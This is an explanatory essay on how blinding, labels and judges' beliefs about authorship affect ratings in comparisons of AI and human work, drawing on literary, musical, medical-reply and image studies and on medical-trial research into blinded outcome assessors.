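# Blinded and unblinded human judges in comparisons of AI and human performance

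## Why some comparisons need judges, and what blinding does

When researchers and companies claim that an AI system matches or beats people at a task, they often support the claim with scores that human judges gave to work by both. The judges may be doctors reading replies to patients, teachers marking essays, or members of the public choosing between two pictures. Their scores depend on the work, but can also depend on what the judges know or believe about who made it. Blinding means withholding that information from them.

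In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people each read five pairs of short passages, drawn from a set of thirty pairs. Both passages in a pair told the same story in the same style, such as Cockney, and readers picked the better attempt at that style. One passage came from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau told the story ninety-nine ways. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the other. Readers picked GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time when the passages were marked only A and B, 47.8% when they carried the correct names, and 61.5% when the names were swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared as Queneau's.

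The passages were the same throughout. A researcher who ran only the unsigned version would report that readers slightly preferred the AI's writing. One who ran only the correctly signed version would report no preference, since 47.8% can't be distinguished from chance. Queneau's reputation may account for some of the shift, because one label carried his name instead of just "human". Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with plainer labels, but only with AI models as judges, so we don't know how much his reputation influenced the human readers.

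### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

Many tasks don't need a judge. A sum can be checked against the correct total, and an election forecast against the result, so it makes no difference what anyone thinks of the contestants. An essay, a picture or a doctor's bedside manner has no correct answer to check against, so someone has to judge how good it is.

Evaluating a professional document usually requires both factual checks and expert judgment. A clerk can check whether the cases cited in a legal memo exist, but a lawyer has to judge how well the memo argues from them. A single overall mark combines the two, so an evaluator's beliefs about the author can bias it even though the citations can be checked objectively.

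A firm rule might make readers less susceptible to labels, as the lipogram among the Queneau exercises suggests. A lipogram is a text that avoids some letter altogether, in this case "e". Wright's translation never breaks the rule, while GPT-4's attempt breaks it nine times. Readers chose GPT-4's version in 12 of 31 cases when it was correctly labeled and in only 6 of 33 when it was labeled as Queneau's, so the human label did not help it. In the exercise titled "Tactile", which has no such rule, the human label raised GPT-4's share by 33 percentage points. But the science fiction pair is also a matter of taste, and there GPT-4's share fell slightly under the human label, from 19 of 31 to 18 of 33. Each figure comes from about thirty readers, so single pairs are weak evidence.

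Haverals and Martin found that readers without labels took 115.7 seconds on average to decide, while readers with labels took roughly 90. This also suggests, but doesn't prove, that people use labels as a shortcut when they have them.

### What a judge can know

The *source* of a piece of work is the person or AI system that produced it. A *judge* is a person who scores or ranks the work; many studies use "rater", "grader" or "assessor" instead. A *blinded* judge has not been told the source. A *true label* states the source correctly, and a *reversed label* deliberately swaps human for AI or AI for human. *Provenance bias* is the change in a score for the same work caused by the judge's belief about its source.

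The last condition, swapping the names, is the important one because it can separate bias from the quality of the essays. If judges who know the sources give AI essays lower marks than human essays, they may dislike AI, or the essays may be dull, and the marks alone can't show which. Isolating the bias requires changing what judges believe about the source without changing the text, and swapping the names does this.

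A judge may be told correctly whether each piece of work is by a human or an AI, told incorrectly, told only that some of the work is by AI, or told nothing. The last two conditions are both called "blinded", but they differ more than the shared term suggests.

Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program by the composer David Cope, writes new pieces in the style of dead composers. In *Sounds Like Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes how, when he lectured on EMI, he told his audiences that they would hear at least one piece by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked them to work out which was which. Usually about two thirds picked the real Bach. These audiences knew that a program had written some of the music, whereas the task and instructions given to the blinded readers of Queneau did not mention AI.

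Judges who are told that some of the work may be AI-generated are likely to try to identify it, even if they were asked only for a score out of ten, and their guesses can then affect their scores as a label would. Judges who aren't told presumably assume that people made everything, which was a safe assumption in 1990 but is a poor one now. Readers therefore need to know whether a study's "blind" judges were told that AI work might be included.

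Real cases can also fall between blinded and unblinded. Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, a magazine profile of Cope, describes one involving Emily Howell, the program that succeeded EMI. The programme notes for a concert in Santa Cruz didn't mention that Emily Howell was a computer program. A chemistry professor in the audience called the performance one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later, he heard a recording of the same concert at a lecture about the software. As Cope remembers it, the professor now called the music pretty but obviously computer-made, with "no heart or soul or depth."

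The programme for the first hearing carried a woman's name, which comes close to a reversed label because it implied a human composer, even though the professor was nominally told nothing until he later learned the truth. Cope had chosen a human-sounding name partly to tease his critics. The two hearings also differed, since one was a live performance and the other was a recording in a lecture room. The story, which comes from Cope and flatters his music, illustrates provenance bias well but doesn't measure it.

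### Controls that leave the source in view

A comparison can take other precautions, such as randomising the order of the items, and still leave its judges unblinded. Organisers shuffle positions because people may favour whichever item they see first, or the one on the left, but shuffling doesn't stop a name printed above the text from influencing them. Haverals and Martin shuffled positions in all three groups, and in the two groups that saw labels, the labels still affected readers' choices.

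"Independent judges" can mean judges who don't confer or judges with no tie to the developer. Both kinds of independence are worth having, but high agreement between judges is not evidence that provenance bias is absent. Ten people who never speak to each other will still agree closely if they have all read the same label and share a distaste for it. Using AI judges doesn't remove the bias. When 13 AI models judged the Queneau pairs, swapping the labels moved their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. Those models were from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

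Equal length and format come closest to blinding, because a difference in presentation can reveal the source or lower a rating by itself. No pianist would record EMI's first album, so Cope used a Disklavier, a piano that plays itself. Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, a piece for the Computer History Museum, quotes him complaining that the first three reviews were negative because the playing sounded stiff. The reviewers had judged the performance rather than the composition Cope wanted them to assess. Having the same human pianist play every piece would have solved that problem, but the sleeve notes could still have revealed the source.

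Unlike blinding, which changes only what the judge knows, equalising the format changes the work being judged. If the AI system's reply to a patient is longer because it answers a question the doctor skipped, cutting both replies to the same length removes a real merit.

### Which way the bias runs

Readers of Queneau marked AI down, and Cope's career offers more extreme examples. According to Pacific Standard, one critic panned a 1989 series of EMI performances at the Santa Cruz Baroque Festival two weeks before it took place. This was purely provenance bias, because there was no performance yet to judge. *Facing the Music* (Cope, 1999) describes a less overt response, in which listeners redefine their terms so that the program's music no longer qualifies for evaluation and they don't have to risk an opinion on it. Cope met similar responses when he looked for a record company. Garcia reports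 that two companies turned him down on the same day, one that released only contemporary music and one that released only classical.

The bias can also favour the machine. An enthusiast may mistake a competent pastiche for a work of genius. In earlier research that Haverals and Martin review, people tended to prefer algorithms for objective forecasting and to distrust them in matters of taste, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task as much as on the judge. Some judges also have something to gain or lose. An employee of the developer would like the system to win, and so would a professor who has predicted in print that it will. An illustrator scoring an image generator may want it to lose. Some judges, aware of their own prejudice, will probably overcorrect.

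If judges know which work is the AI's and still prefer it, the AI's true lead isn't necessarily larger than the measured one. Its developer might argue that it must be, because people are known to dislike AI. That follows only if these particular judges were biased against AI on this task, and there is no way to tell from their scores whether they were.

### From Turing's game to the Oregon concert

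The idea of hiding the source to compare a machine with a person dates back at least to Turing (1950). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and questions them to decide which is the man and which is the woman. Their answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that tone of voice doesn't help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He doesn't make clear whether the interrogator is a warned judge, who knows that a machine has joined, or an unwarned one.

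The interrogator in Turing's imitation game judges the player's identity, and a worse answer can sometimes be more convincing. In one of Turing's specimen questions, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gives an answer that is wrong by 100. That answer would lose in an arithmetic test but is rather a good one in the imitation game, since an instant correct total would look mechanical. Turing also noted the reverse case: a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Another specimen question, a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, would have called for a judgement of quality, but the player declines to attempt it.

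The best-known musical version took place at the University of Oregon, in October 1997 according to an essay by Vogt, Murray and Tong. The pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach himself, one by the computer program EMI, and one by Steve Larson, a music professor at the university. Listeners had to say who wrote each piece. Garcia reports that they took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's. Larson told the *New York Times* that he found it "very disconcerting".

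The accounts differ in some details. Vogt and colleagues say Larson issued the challenge, whereas Garcia says Hofstadter organised the event and places him at Oregon, though he taught at Indiana University. More important for using the concert as evidence, Garcia gives no vote count, so the audience's "choice" could have been a landslide or a narrow plurality. He also doesn't say who selected EMI's piece, or from how many. The program once produced 5,000 chorales while Cope was out, so someone could have picked an unusually good one, and blinding the audience would not correct for that.

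The design was better than it may look, though. One pianist played all the pieces, which removed the stiffness that reviewers had complained of on the album. Including Larson's piece also meant that listeners couldn't simply credit whatever sounded not quite like Bach to the computer. The vote didn't measure whether anyone liked the music. A listener could have taken EMI's piece for Bach's and still enjoyed Larson's more.

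Later tests used the same question with more listeners. *DeepBach* (2016) introduced a program that writes chorales in Bach's style. In its listening test, 1,272 people heard one extract at a time and chose between "Bach" and "Computer". About half the votes on the program's extracts were for "Bach". Listeners with more musical training told the two apart more accurately, which makes blinding harder because an organiser would most want those listeners as judges of quality. But trained listeners can also be wrong. When Hofstadter played one mazurka by Chopin and one by the program EMI at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook EMI's for Chopin's.

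## How belief about the source changes a score

Blinded judges can still guess who made the work, and they can guess wrong, as most of the Eastman faculty did. To work out how much their beliefs distorted a score, we need to know what the judges believed, whether they got it from a label or guessed.

### A simple model

The model that follows is a deliberate simplification, put together for the purpose and not taken from any of the studies discussed here. Suppose a judge starts from the score a piece would get if she were sure a person had made it, then adjusts for any belief that AI made it:

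score = quality + *b* × belief

Belief runs from 0 (the judge is certain that a person made the work) to 1 (the judge is certain that AI did). The provenance bias, *b*, is measured in points and is negative if judges give work lower scores when they believe AI made it. "Quality" here means the score at a belief of 0, which may not match the work's real merit.

Averaging over all the AI work and all the human work, then subtracting, gives

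observed AI lead = *D* + *b*(pA − pH)

*D* is the lead when belief about the source is held equal. pA is the share of AI work that judges believe to be AI, and pH is the share of human work that they believe to be AI. Only the difference between these shares affects the reported lead. Suspicious judges who attribute 90% of both AI and human work to AI will give low marks to both, but the lead they report is still *D*.

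Medical statistics has a precedent for *D*. Patients in a drug trial often guess whether they got the drug or the placebo, and their guess affects how they feel. Arandjelović (2012), in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, proposed grouping patients by what they believe they received, then comparing treated with untreated patients only within each group. In simulated trials, this method recovered the treatment effect he had built in. It's less clear how well it would work with real patients, because their beliefs may depend partly on the outcome, as when someone who gets better concludes that the pills were real.

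### Four cases

If the labels are true and judges believe them, pA is 1 and pH is 0, so the observed lead is *D* + *b*. A system that is really half a point ahead will appear to tie if judges take half a point off for AI. Reversing the labels gives *D* − *b*, so the average of the two results is *D*.

The Queneau experiment allows a rough check of the model. The midpoint between GPT-4's win rates under true and reversed labels is 54.65%, and readers who saw no labels chose its passages 55.3% of the time. The model predicts this agreement if readers without labels suspected neither passage of being AI-written, or suspected both equally. With a sample of 556 people, though, chance alone would usually produce a larger gap.

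Under perfect blinding, pA equals pH and the observed lead is *D*. This holds even if judges have suspicions, as long as they suspect both kinds of work equally.

Blinding partly fails when judges can guess the source better than chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online quiz from late 2024 in which 11,123 people sorted 50 pictures into human and AI. Participants attributed 58% of the AI pictures (pA) and 37% of the human ones (pH) to AI. The difference is 0.21, so if the same people had been scoring the pictures, about a fifth of the full label effect would have remained. When a set has equal numbers of AI and human pieces, pA − pH is twice the share of correct guesses, minus one, so even guessing right 60% of the time leaves a fifth of the bias in place.

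Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people, not told who wrote what, rated five poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and five by poets including Shakespeare and Dickinson. The AI poems led by 1.12 points on a seven-point scale. Readers guessed "AI" less often for the AI poems (39%) than for the human ones (45%), a difference of −0.06. Other participants saw labels, and naming a human poet instead of an AI program raised ratings by 0.81, so *b* is about −0.81. (A plain "human" label might well raise them less than a famous name.) The distortion is −0.81 × −0.06, or about +0.05, which puts *D* at 1.07.

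So a prejudice against AI slightly helped the AI, because readers applied it to the wrong poems. The effect is trivial here only because the wrong guesses nearly cancelled out. Judges who were confidently wrong, as the Eastman faculty were, would push the result towards *D* − *b*, and the result of a properly blinded study would then favour the AI by almost the full bias.

Plugging guesses into the formula like this treats belief as a cause of the score, but belief may be a consequence of it. In the poetry data, each extra point a reader gave a poem was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance that the reader then called it human. In the picture quiz, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human when it was their favourite, and the association was positive for all 50 pictures. People may enjoy a work more because they think a human made it. They may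 also reason that anything so moving must have had a person behind it, in which case the guess is a by-product of the score, and subtracting *b*(pA − pH) would correct for a distortion that never happened. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations with these data, but an experiment that assigns the belief at random can.

### Sixty-five answers to patients

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) reused 65 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT, from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues. They separately randomised which answer a participant read and whether the participant was led to believe that a physician or a chatbot had written it. Each person read a single question and answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 on empathy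 and four other qualities. The analysis covers 1,454 people.

Mean empathy for the chatbot's answers was 3.30 when the label said chatbot and 3.65 when it said physician. For the physicians' answers the means were 2.33 and 2.58. Both kinds of answer therefore did better under a physician's name, by 0.35 and 0.25 points, which makes *b* about −0.30. The chatbot's lead depends on which of the four means one subtracts:

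| Rating | Both labelled chatbot | Both labelled physician | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| Quality | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Liking | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Trust | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| How good | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 1.27 |

With labels held equal, the chatbot leads on empathy by about 1.0. An evaluator who used only true labels would have reported a lead of 0.72, and one who swapped them would have reported 1.32. The chatbot wins in all three cases, so the bias changes only the size of its lead on empathy. The label affects trust most, with true labels removing nearly half of the chatbot's lead. A weaker chatbot, ahead by 0.3 on trust with labels held equal, would have appeared to lose under true labels.

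If *D* and *b* are averages over the four means, these numbers had to fit the formula, because *D* + *b* then equals the true-label lead by arithmetic. The assumption that could have failed is that the label changes the ratings of both kinds of answer by the same amount. It held for trust, where the change was 0.36 for each. For liking, the chatbot label lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers by 0.41 and of the physicians' by only 0.19. Ruben and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction on any rating, but the degrees of freedom suggest that the test's sample was about sixty questions, not 1,454 people, and it could easily have missed a difference of that size. If the difference is real, there is no single *D* for liking, because the lead depends on what everyone believes about the source.

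The article also contains an unexplained discrepancy. In a separate comparison that pools the labels, mean empathy is 3.25 for the chatbot's answers and 2.60 for the physicians', a lead of only 0.65. But 3.25 is below both of the chatbot means given above, and 2.60 is above both of the physician means, so no weighting of those means can produce the pooled figures. The direction of the result looks reliable, but the means don't look accurate to two decimal places, or perhaps even to one.

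### The missing participants

A more serious weakness is how participants were excluded. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded 1,030. Participants had to pass an attention question, summarise the patient's question accurately, and correctly report the stated author. Of those who remained, 978 had read an answer labelled physician and only 476 an answer labelled chatbot. If the random assignment was even, about 1,242 people started under each label, and 79% of the physician-label readers remained, compared with 38% of the chatbot-label readers. The label shouldn't much affect whether someone can summarise a question, so the requirement to report the stated author probably caused most of this difference.

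Excluding people who missed the label can undo the randomisation, because it happens after people have been assigned to groups. Researchers do it because a label can't affect someone who didn't notice it. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that the exclusion has the same effect as people quitting the groups at different rates, and can bias the result in either direction and by any amount. The practice is safe if the treatment doesn't influence who passes the check, but unequal pass rates between groups are evidence that it does.

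People may fail such a question for reasons directly related to their ratings. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read an invented news story about either an economic decline or a boom, then reported which it was. Their answers reflected what they already thought about the economy. Similarly, a reader may remember a warm, careful answer to a patient as a doctor's even though it was labelled as a chatbot's. Excluding that reader removes a high rating from the chatbot-label group and makes *b* look worse than it is. Coders in the empathy study found the physicians' answers far more hurried than ChatGPT's, so a reader might also decide that a curt answer came from a busy doctor, whatever the label said. Excluding her removes a low rating, which can have the opposite effect on *b*.

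So the estimate of −0.30 for *b* is shaky. Aronow and colleagues offer a way to calculate the best and worst cases, but it helps little when losses are this uneven. Assuming even assignment, the calculation for the physician label would rest on the highest or lowest 22% or so of the scores, and the resulting range would almost certainly be too wide to settle even the sign of *b*. The estimate of *D* is more reliable because it compares people under the same label, where the groups stayed close in size (246 and 230 under the chatbot label, 475 and 503 under the physician label). However, as Aronow and colleagues also point out, groups of similar size can still differ in who is in them.

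*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) offers a better method. It accounts for the check itself being unreliable, since some people pass by luck and others fail because they misread the question. It shows that three separate checks, if their errors are unrelated, are enough to estimate the effect among people who really took in the treatment. The empathy study had only one question about the author. A simpler method is to keep all the participants and compare them by the label they were assigned. This preserves the randomisation, but it measures the effect of stating a source, which is slightly different from the effect of believing it.

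### When judges see both

Each participant in the empathy study read only one answer. In most head-to-head comparisons, the same judge scores both AI and human work, so a label on one piece can change the score of another.

In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) showed 789 people the same two paintings in the same order and varied only the labels. When labelled as human-made, the second painting averaged 4.62 for creativity if the first was also labelled human-made, and 4.85 if the first was labelled AI-made. Another experiment with more pictures and a representative sample of Americans found a similar rise, from 4.95 to 5.14.

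The additive model can't account for this result. Judges believed in both conditions that a person had made the second painting, so its belief term is zero both times and its score shouldn't change. Describing the result requires an extra term, a contrast bonus *c* added to the score of human work when it is shown next to AI work. The observed lead under true labels then becomes *D* + *b* − *c*.

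The bonus isn't small compared with the bias itself. In the first of those experiments, the second painting scored 4.24 when it was labeled as AI-made and followed one labeled as human-made. That was 0.38 lower than its score when both paintings were labeled human, and 0.61 lower than its score when it was the human-labeled painting in a mixed pair. A label effect measured on isolated items may therefore understate the effect when judges see AI-labeled and human-labeled work side by side.

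The bias *b* may also change with the other items a judge sees. Horton and colleagues found that AI labels lowered ratings on all eight of their scales, including colourfulness and complexity, when each person saw a mixture of labels. When everyone in a group saw only one kind of label, the differences in colourfulness and complexity were no longer significant, while those in skill and expense remained. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a related result from earlier research with human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only if readers thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The paper also describes studies of warnings on disputed news, in which the items without a warning gained credibility. A judge in a labelled AI-versus-human comparison always sees a mixture, so the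 results from mixed conditions are the relevant ones.

Telling blinded judges that some of the work is by AI is a milder case. In the model, the warning raises pA and pH together, so every score falls and the lead does not change. One of the art experiments is consistent with the fall in scores. People who knew that some unspecified pictures were by AI rated the pictures as less skilful than did people who had heard nothing about AI. Whether the lead actually stays the same depends on what the warned judges then guess about the source of each work.

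### Should a judge use the source?

All of this treats *b* as an error, and there is a respectable argument that it needn't be one. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, consider an employer who sees an applicant's test score and also knows the average skill of the group the applicant belongs to. The test measures skill with some random error. The employer's best estimate of the applicant's skill is

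estimate = (1 − *r*) × group average + *r* × test score

where *r* is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. Aigner and Cain were writing about race and sex, but the algebra works for any grouping, including people and AI systems.

Suppose a judge is in the employer's position. She reads two essays, and each seems to her to deserve a 7 out of 10. She knows that her reading has a reliability of 0.6, that essays from this AI system average 5, and that essays from these students average 6. Her best estimates are therefore 6.2 for the AI essay and 6.6 for the student's. She scores the AI essay 0.4 lower even though she has no distaste for machines. In general, *b* for such a judge equals (1 − *r*) times the difference between the group averages, and it disappears only if her reading is perfectly reliable.

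Readers often judge an answer poorly from its text alone. In a 2024 study by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, four physicians graded 150 medical answers from a language model and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group. Lay readers who didn't know the source rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and they guessed the source no better than chance. A reader who knew that such an answer came from the model, and knew the model's record, would have had a reason for caution that the text didn't give.

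Experts can also miss hidden faults. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up on research proposals that blinded reviewers had already scored. Those reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human experts' ideas, by 6.00 to 4.83 on a ten-point scale. Then 43 researchers each spent about a hundred hours carrying out one of the ideas, and new reviewers scored the results. The score for the AI ideas fell to 4.13, while the score for the human ideas barely changed, at 4.78. With one data point per idea, the final difference isn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops is. A reviewer who knew which of the original proposals came from AI and took a point off for it would have come closer to the final scores.

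On this view, blinding also makes a real gap between AI and human work look smaller. Sensible judges allow for noise in their readings, and those who don't know the source have to do so by pulling every score towards the same overall average. In the essay example, this shrinks a true gap of 1 point to about 0.6. Judges who know the source, and have the right average in mind for each, recover the full gap.

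But they do need the right averages, and this is where the argument fails for evaluations. Aigner and Cain assume that employers' beliefs about group averages are correct, on the grounds that competition weeds out employers who get them wrong. Nobody goes out of business for misjudging an essay in a study. More to the point, the average quality of the AI's work is what the evaluation is meant to find out. If judges walk in with an assumed gap, the result under true labels is

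reported gap = *r* × true gap + (1 − *r*) × assumed gap

Suppose the system has improved and now performs as well as the students, but the judges still assume it is a point behind. With *r* at 0.6, they will report that it trails by 0.4 points, and that entire gap comes from their assumption. The judges in the next study, having read this result, will assume part of that gap when they score.

Assumptions about AI also go out of date quickly. The ideas in the execution study came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A reviewer who learned from that study to discount AI proposals would be rash to apply the same discount to the systems of late 2026.

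The argument for using the source is much stronger for a patient than for an evaluator. A patient deciding whether to act on one answer isn't trying to measure how good chatbots are, and has good reason to want to know who wrote it. An evaluator with a noisy measurement should get a better one. The reviewers who marked down the AI's ideas after execution were also blinded. They learned about the hidden faults from the experiments, without being told whose ideas they were.

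## Medical trials that compared blinded and unblinded assessors

Medicine has the longest record of measuring how an evaluator's knowledge affects a score. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, date blinding as an established principle to around 1950. Every trial of a drug or an operation compares groups of patients, and in most of them somebody has to judge how each patient did. Researchers can therefore re-examine thousands of published trials, some with blinding and some without. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, counted 47 studies of the effect of blinding as of May 2022.

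A trial can blind the patients, the staff who treat them, and the *outcome assessors* who record the results. The assessors are the closest match to judges of AI work, because deciding whether a wound has healed doesn't change the wound, whereas a patient's belief about her treatment can change how she feels.

Trials can often blind the assessor even when they can't blind anyone else. A surgeon knows which operation she performed, but a colleague who wasn't there can judge the result from a photograph. In *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015) identified 125 trials, among those published in four leading journals in 2010, in which some of the people involved knew who was getting which treatment and the main outcome needed an assessor. Only 33 reported that the assessor was blinded, and 64 gave no information either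 way.

### Two assessors for the same patients

A few trials have used both kinds of assessor on the same patients. For example, the treating doctor might record whether an ulcer has healed, and a second person who doesn't know the treatment might then judge the same ulcer. In the model above, the unblinded assessor reports *D* + *b* and the blinded one reports *D*, so the difference between their reports is the bias.

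Researchers often cite a multiple sclerosis trial that Noseworthy and colleagues reported in 1994. One of its two treatments was plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the patient's blood. Neurologists who knew which patients had received it found a statistically significant effect, but those who didn't know found none. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, point out that this discrepancy appeared at some time points but not others, and for only one of the treatments. They searched for all randomised trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same yes-or-no outcome, and obtained usable data from 21, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as how severe a patient's angina was or whether a fracture had healed.

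The blinded and unblinded assessors sometimes differed in more than blinding. One might be a nurse and the other a physician, or one might see the wound and the other a photograph of it. Every trial had at least one possible confounder of this sort, though Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that these had affected the results.

### How much the unblinded assessors exaggerated

For yes-or-no outcomes, the result is a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients who didn't recover divided by the number who did. Dividing the treated group's odds by the control group's gives an odds ratio, which is below 1 if the treatment helps. Hróbjartsson and colleagues divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' in each trial, and the average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

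The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 36% lower than the blinded assessors', which made the treatments look better. Suppose blinded assessors count 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls, an odds ratio of 0.67. A 36% reduction gives 0.43, which is what unblinded assessors would get if they counted 30 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the controls. The apparent benefit would double from 10 fewer failures per 100 patients to 20.

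The same group then studied outcomes scored on a scale in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), and outcomes that record the time until an event in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports all three results together.

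For scales, the difference in standardised means was −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06). This is the treatment effect found by unblinded assessors minus the effect found by blinded ones, both measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely patients' scores spread. On a symptom scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, the unblinded assessors would credit the treatment with an extra 2.3 points of improvement. A difference of that size can matter because many treatments have small effects. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) gives the same result as a 68% exaggeration, which implies that the blinded assessors saw an effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

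For time-to-event outcomes, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). A hazard ratio compares how fast an event, such as a relapse, occurs in the treated and control groups. If blinded assessors found that treated patients relapsed at 80% of the control group's rate, unblinded assessors would typically put it at about 58%.

Very few changed verdicts were enough to produce the bias in the yes-or-no trials. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, a rate that by itself would have given little sign of bias. Changing the unblinded verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment's effect. In the multiple sclerosis trial, changing the verdict on two of the 140 patients would have been enough.

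The unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups. They recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the control group (563 against 686) and 35% fewer in the treated group (421 against 649). The simple model doesn't predict leniency towards both. Perhaps doctors like to see all their patients do well, and only the extra leniency towards the treated patients exaggerates the treatment's benefit. Generous marks for human work therefore don't rule out a bias in favour of an AI system.

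### Comparisons between different trials

Most research on blinding uses a less direct method. Researchers take a meta-analysis, which pools many trials of the same treatment, and compare its trials that had blinded assessors with those that didn't. They repeat this for many meta-analyses and average the results. Page and colleagues combined four such studies and got a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), which means almost no difference on average.

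Those four studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, that leave little room for bias. Mixing them would dilute any effect. One large between-trial study that Page and colleagues review separated the outcomes. It compared trials that weren't double-blind with trials that were, and its ratio was 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes and 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) for deaths. That comparison can't isolate the effect of blinding the assessors.

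The 2020 study by Moustgaard and colleagues, known as MetaBLIND, did not support that explanation. It screened 1,042 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and analysed 1,153 trials. Its comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors used only subjective outcomes, in 46 meta-analyses containing 397 trials. The ratio was again 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). It rose from 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgement to 1.05 for a moderate amount and 1.10 for a lot, whereas it should fall if judgement lets bias in, although the uncertainty around each figure is wide.

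Moustgaard and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, and they advised researchers to keep blinding assessors until someone had replicated the work. Hróbjartsson was the senior author of MetaBLIND and the lead author of the within-trial studies, so the differing results don't come from rival groups.

### Why the designs disagree

Trials with blinded assessors also differ in many other ways from trials without them. In MetaBLIND, the odds that a trial had properly concealed which group the next patient would join were three times as high if its assessors were blinded. But this sort of confounding makes the puzzle worse, because sloppy trials tend to exaggerate benefits. If the unblinded trials were also sloppier, they should have looked more biased than unblinded assessment alone would make them.

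Moustgaard and colleagues suggest a difference between trials that would have the opposite effect. Some trials test a treatment under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients who don't always take their pills. These trials may be less likely to use blinding, and the treatment may really do less good in them. If the unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit, this can offset the smaller real benefit and leave a ratio near 1.

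The sample may also leave out the cases where blinding matters most. A meta-analysis is useful here only if it contains both blinded and unblinded trials, and a field where everybody considers blinding essential may have no unblinded trials. Misclassified trials would also pull the ratio towards 1, as would blinded assessors who found out during the trial which treatment a patient had received.

The within-trial studies avoid most of these problems, but few trials use two sets of assessors, and those that do may not be typical. Investigators might use two sets because they already suspect that the outcome is easy to misjudge, in which case 36% would be too high for trials in general.

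Pitre and colleagues graded the evidence on a four-step scale of certainty, from high to very low. Their figures for assessors and yes-or-no outcomes were:

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% CI) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
| Between trials, least adjusted | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

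The bottom row shows MetaBLIND alone. With twelve studies pooled instead of Page and colleagues' four, the between-trial evidence shows exaggeration, so it is no longer correct to say that this design finds none. The within-trial estimate is much closer to 1 than the original 0.64 because Pitre and colleagues pooled more trials.

Pitre and colleagues graded their certainty that the bias is at least 10%, the size they considered large enough to matter, which is a stricter test than whether any bias exists. They marked down the within-trial evidence because its interval extends to 0.92, a bias of 8%. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) and rated the certainty as high.

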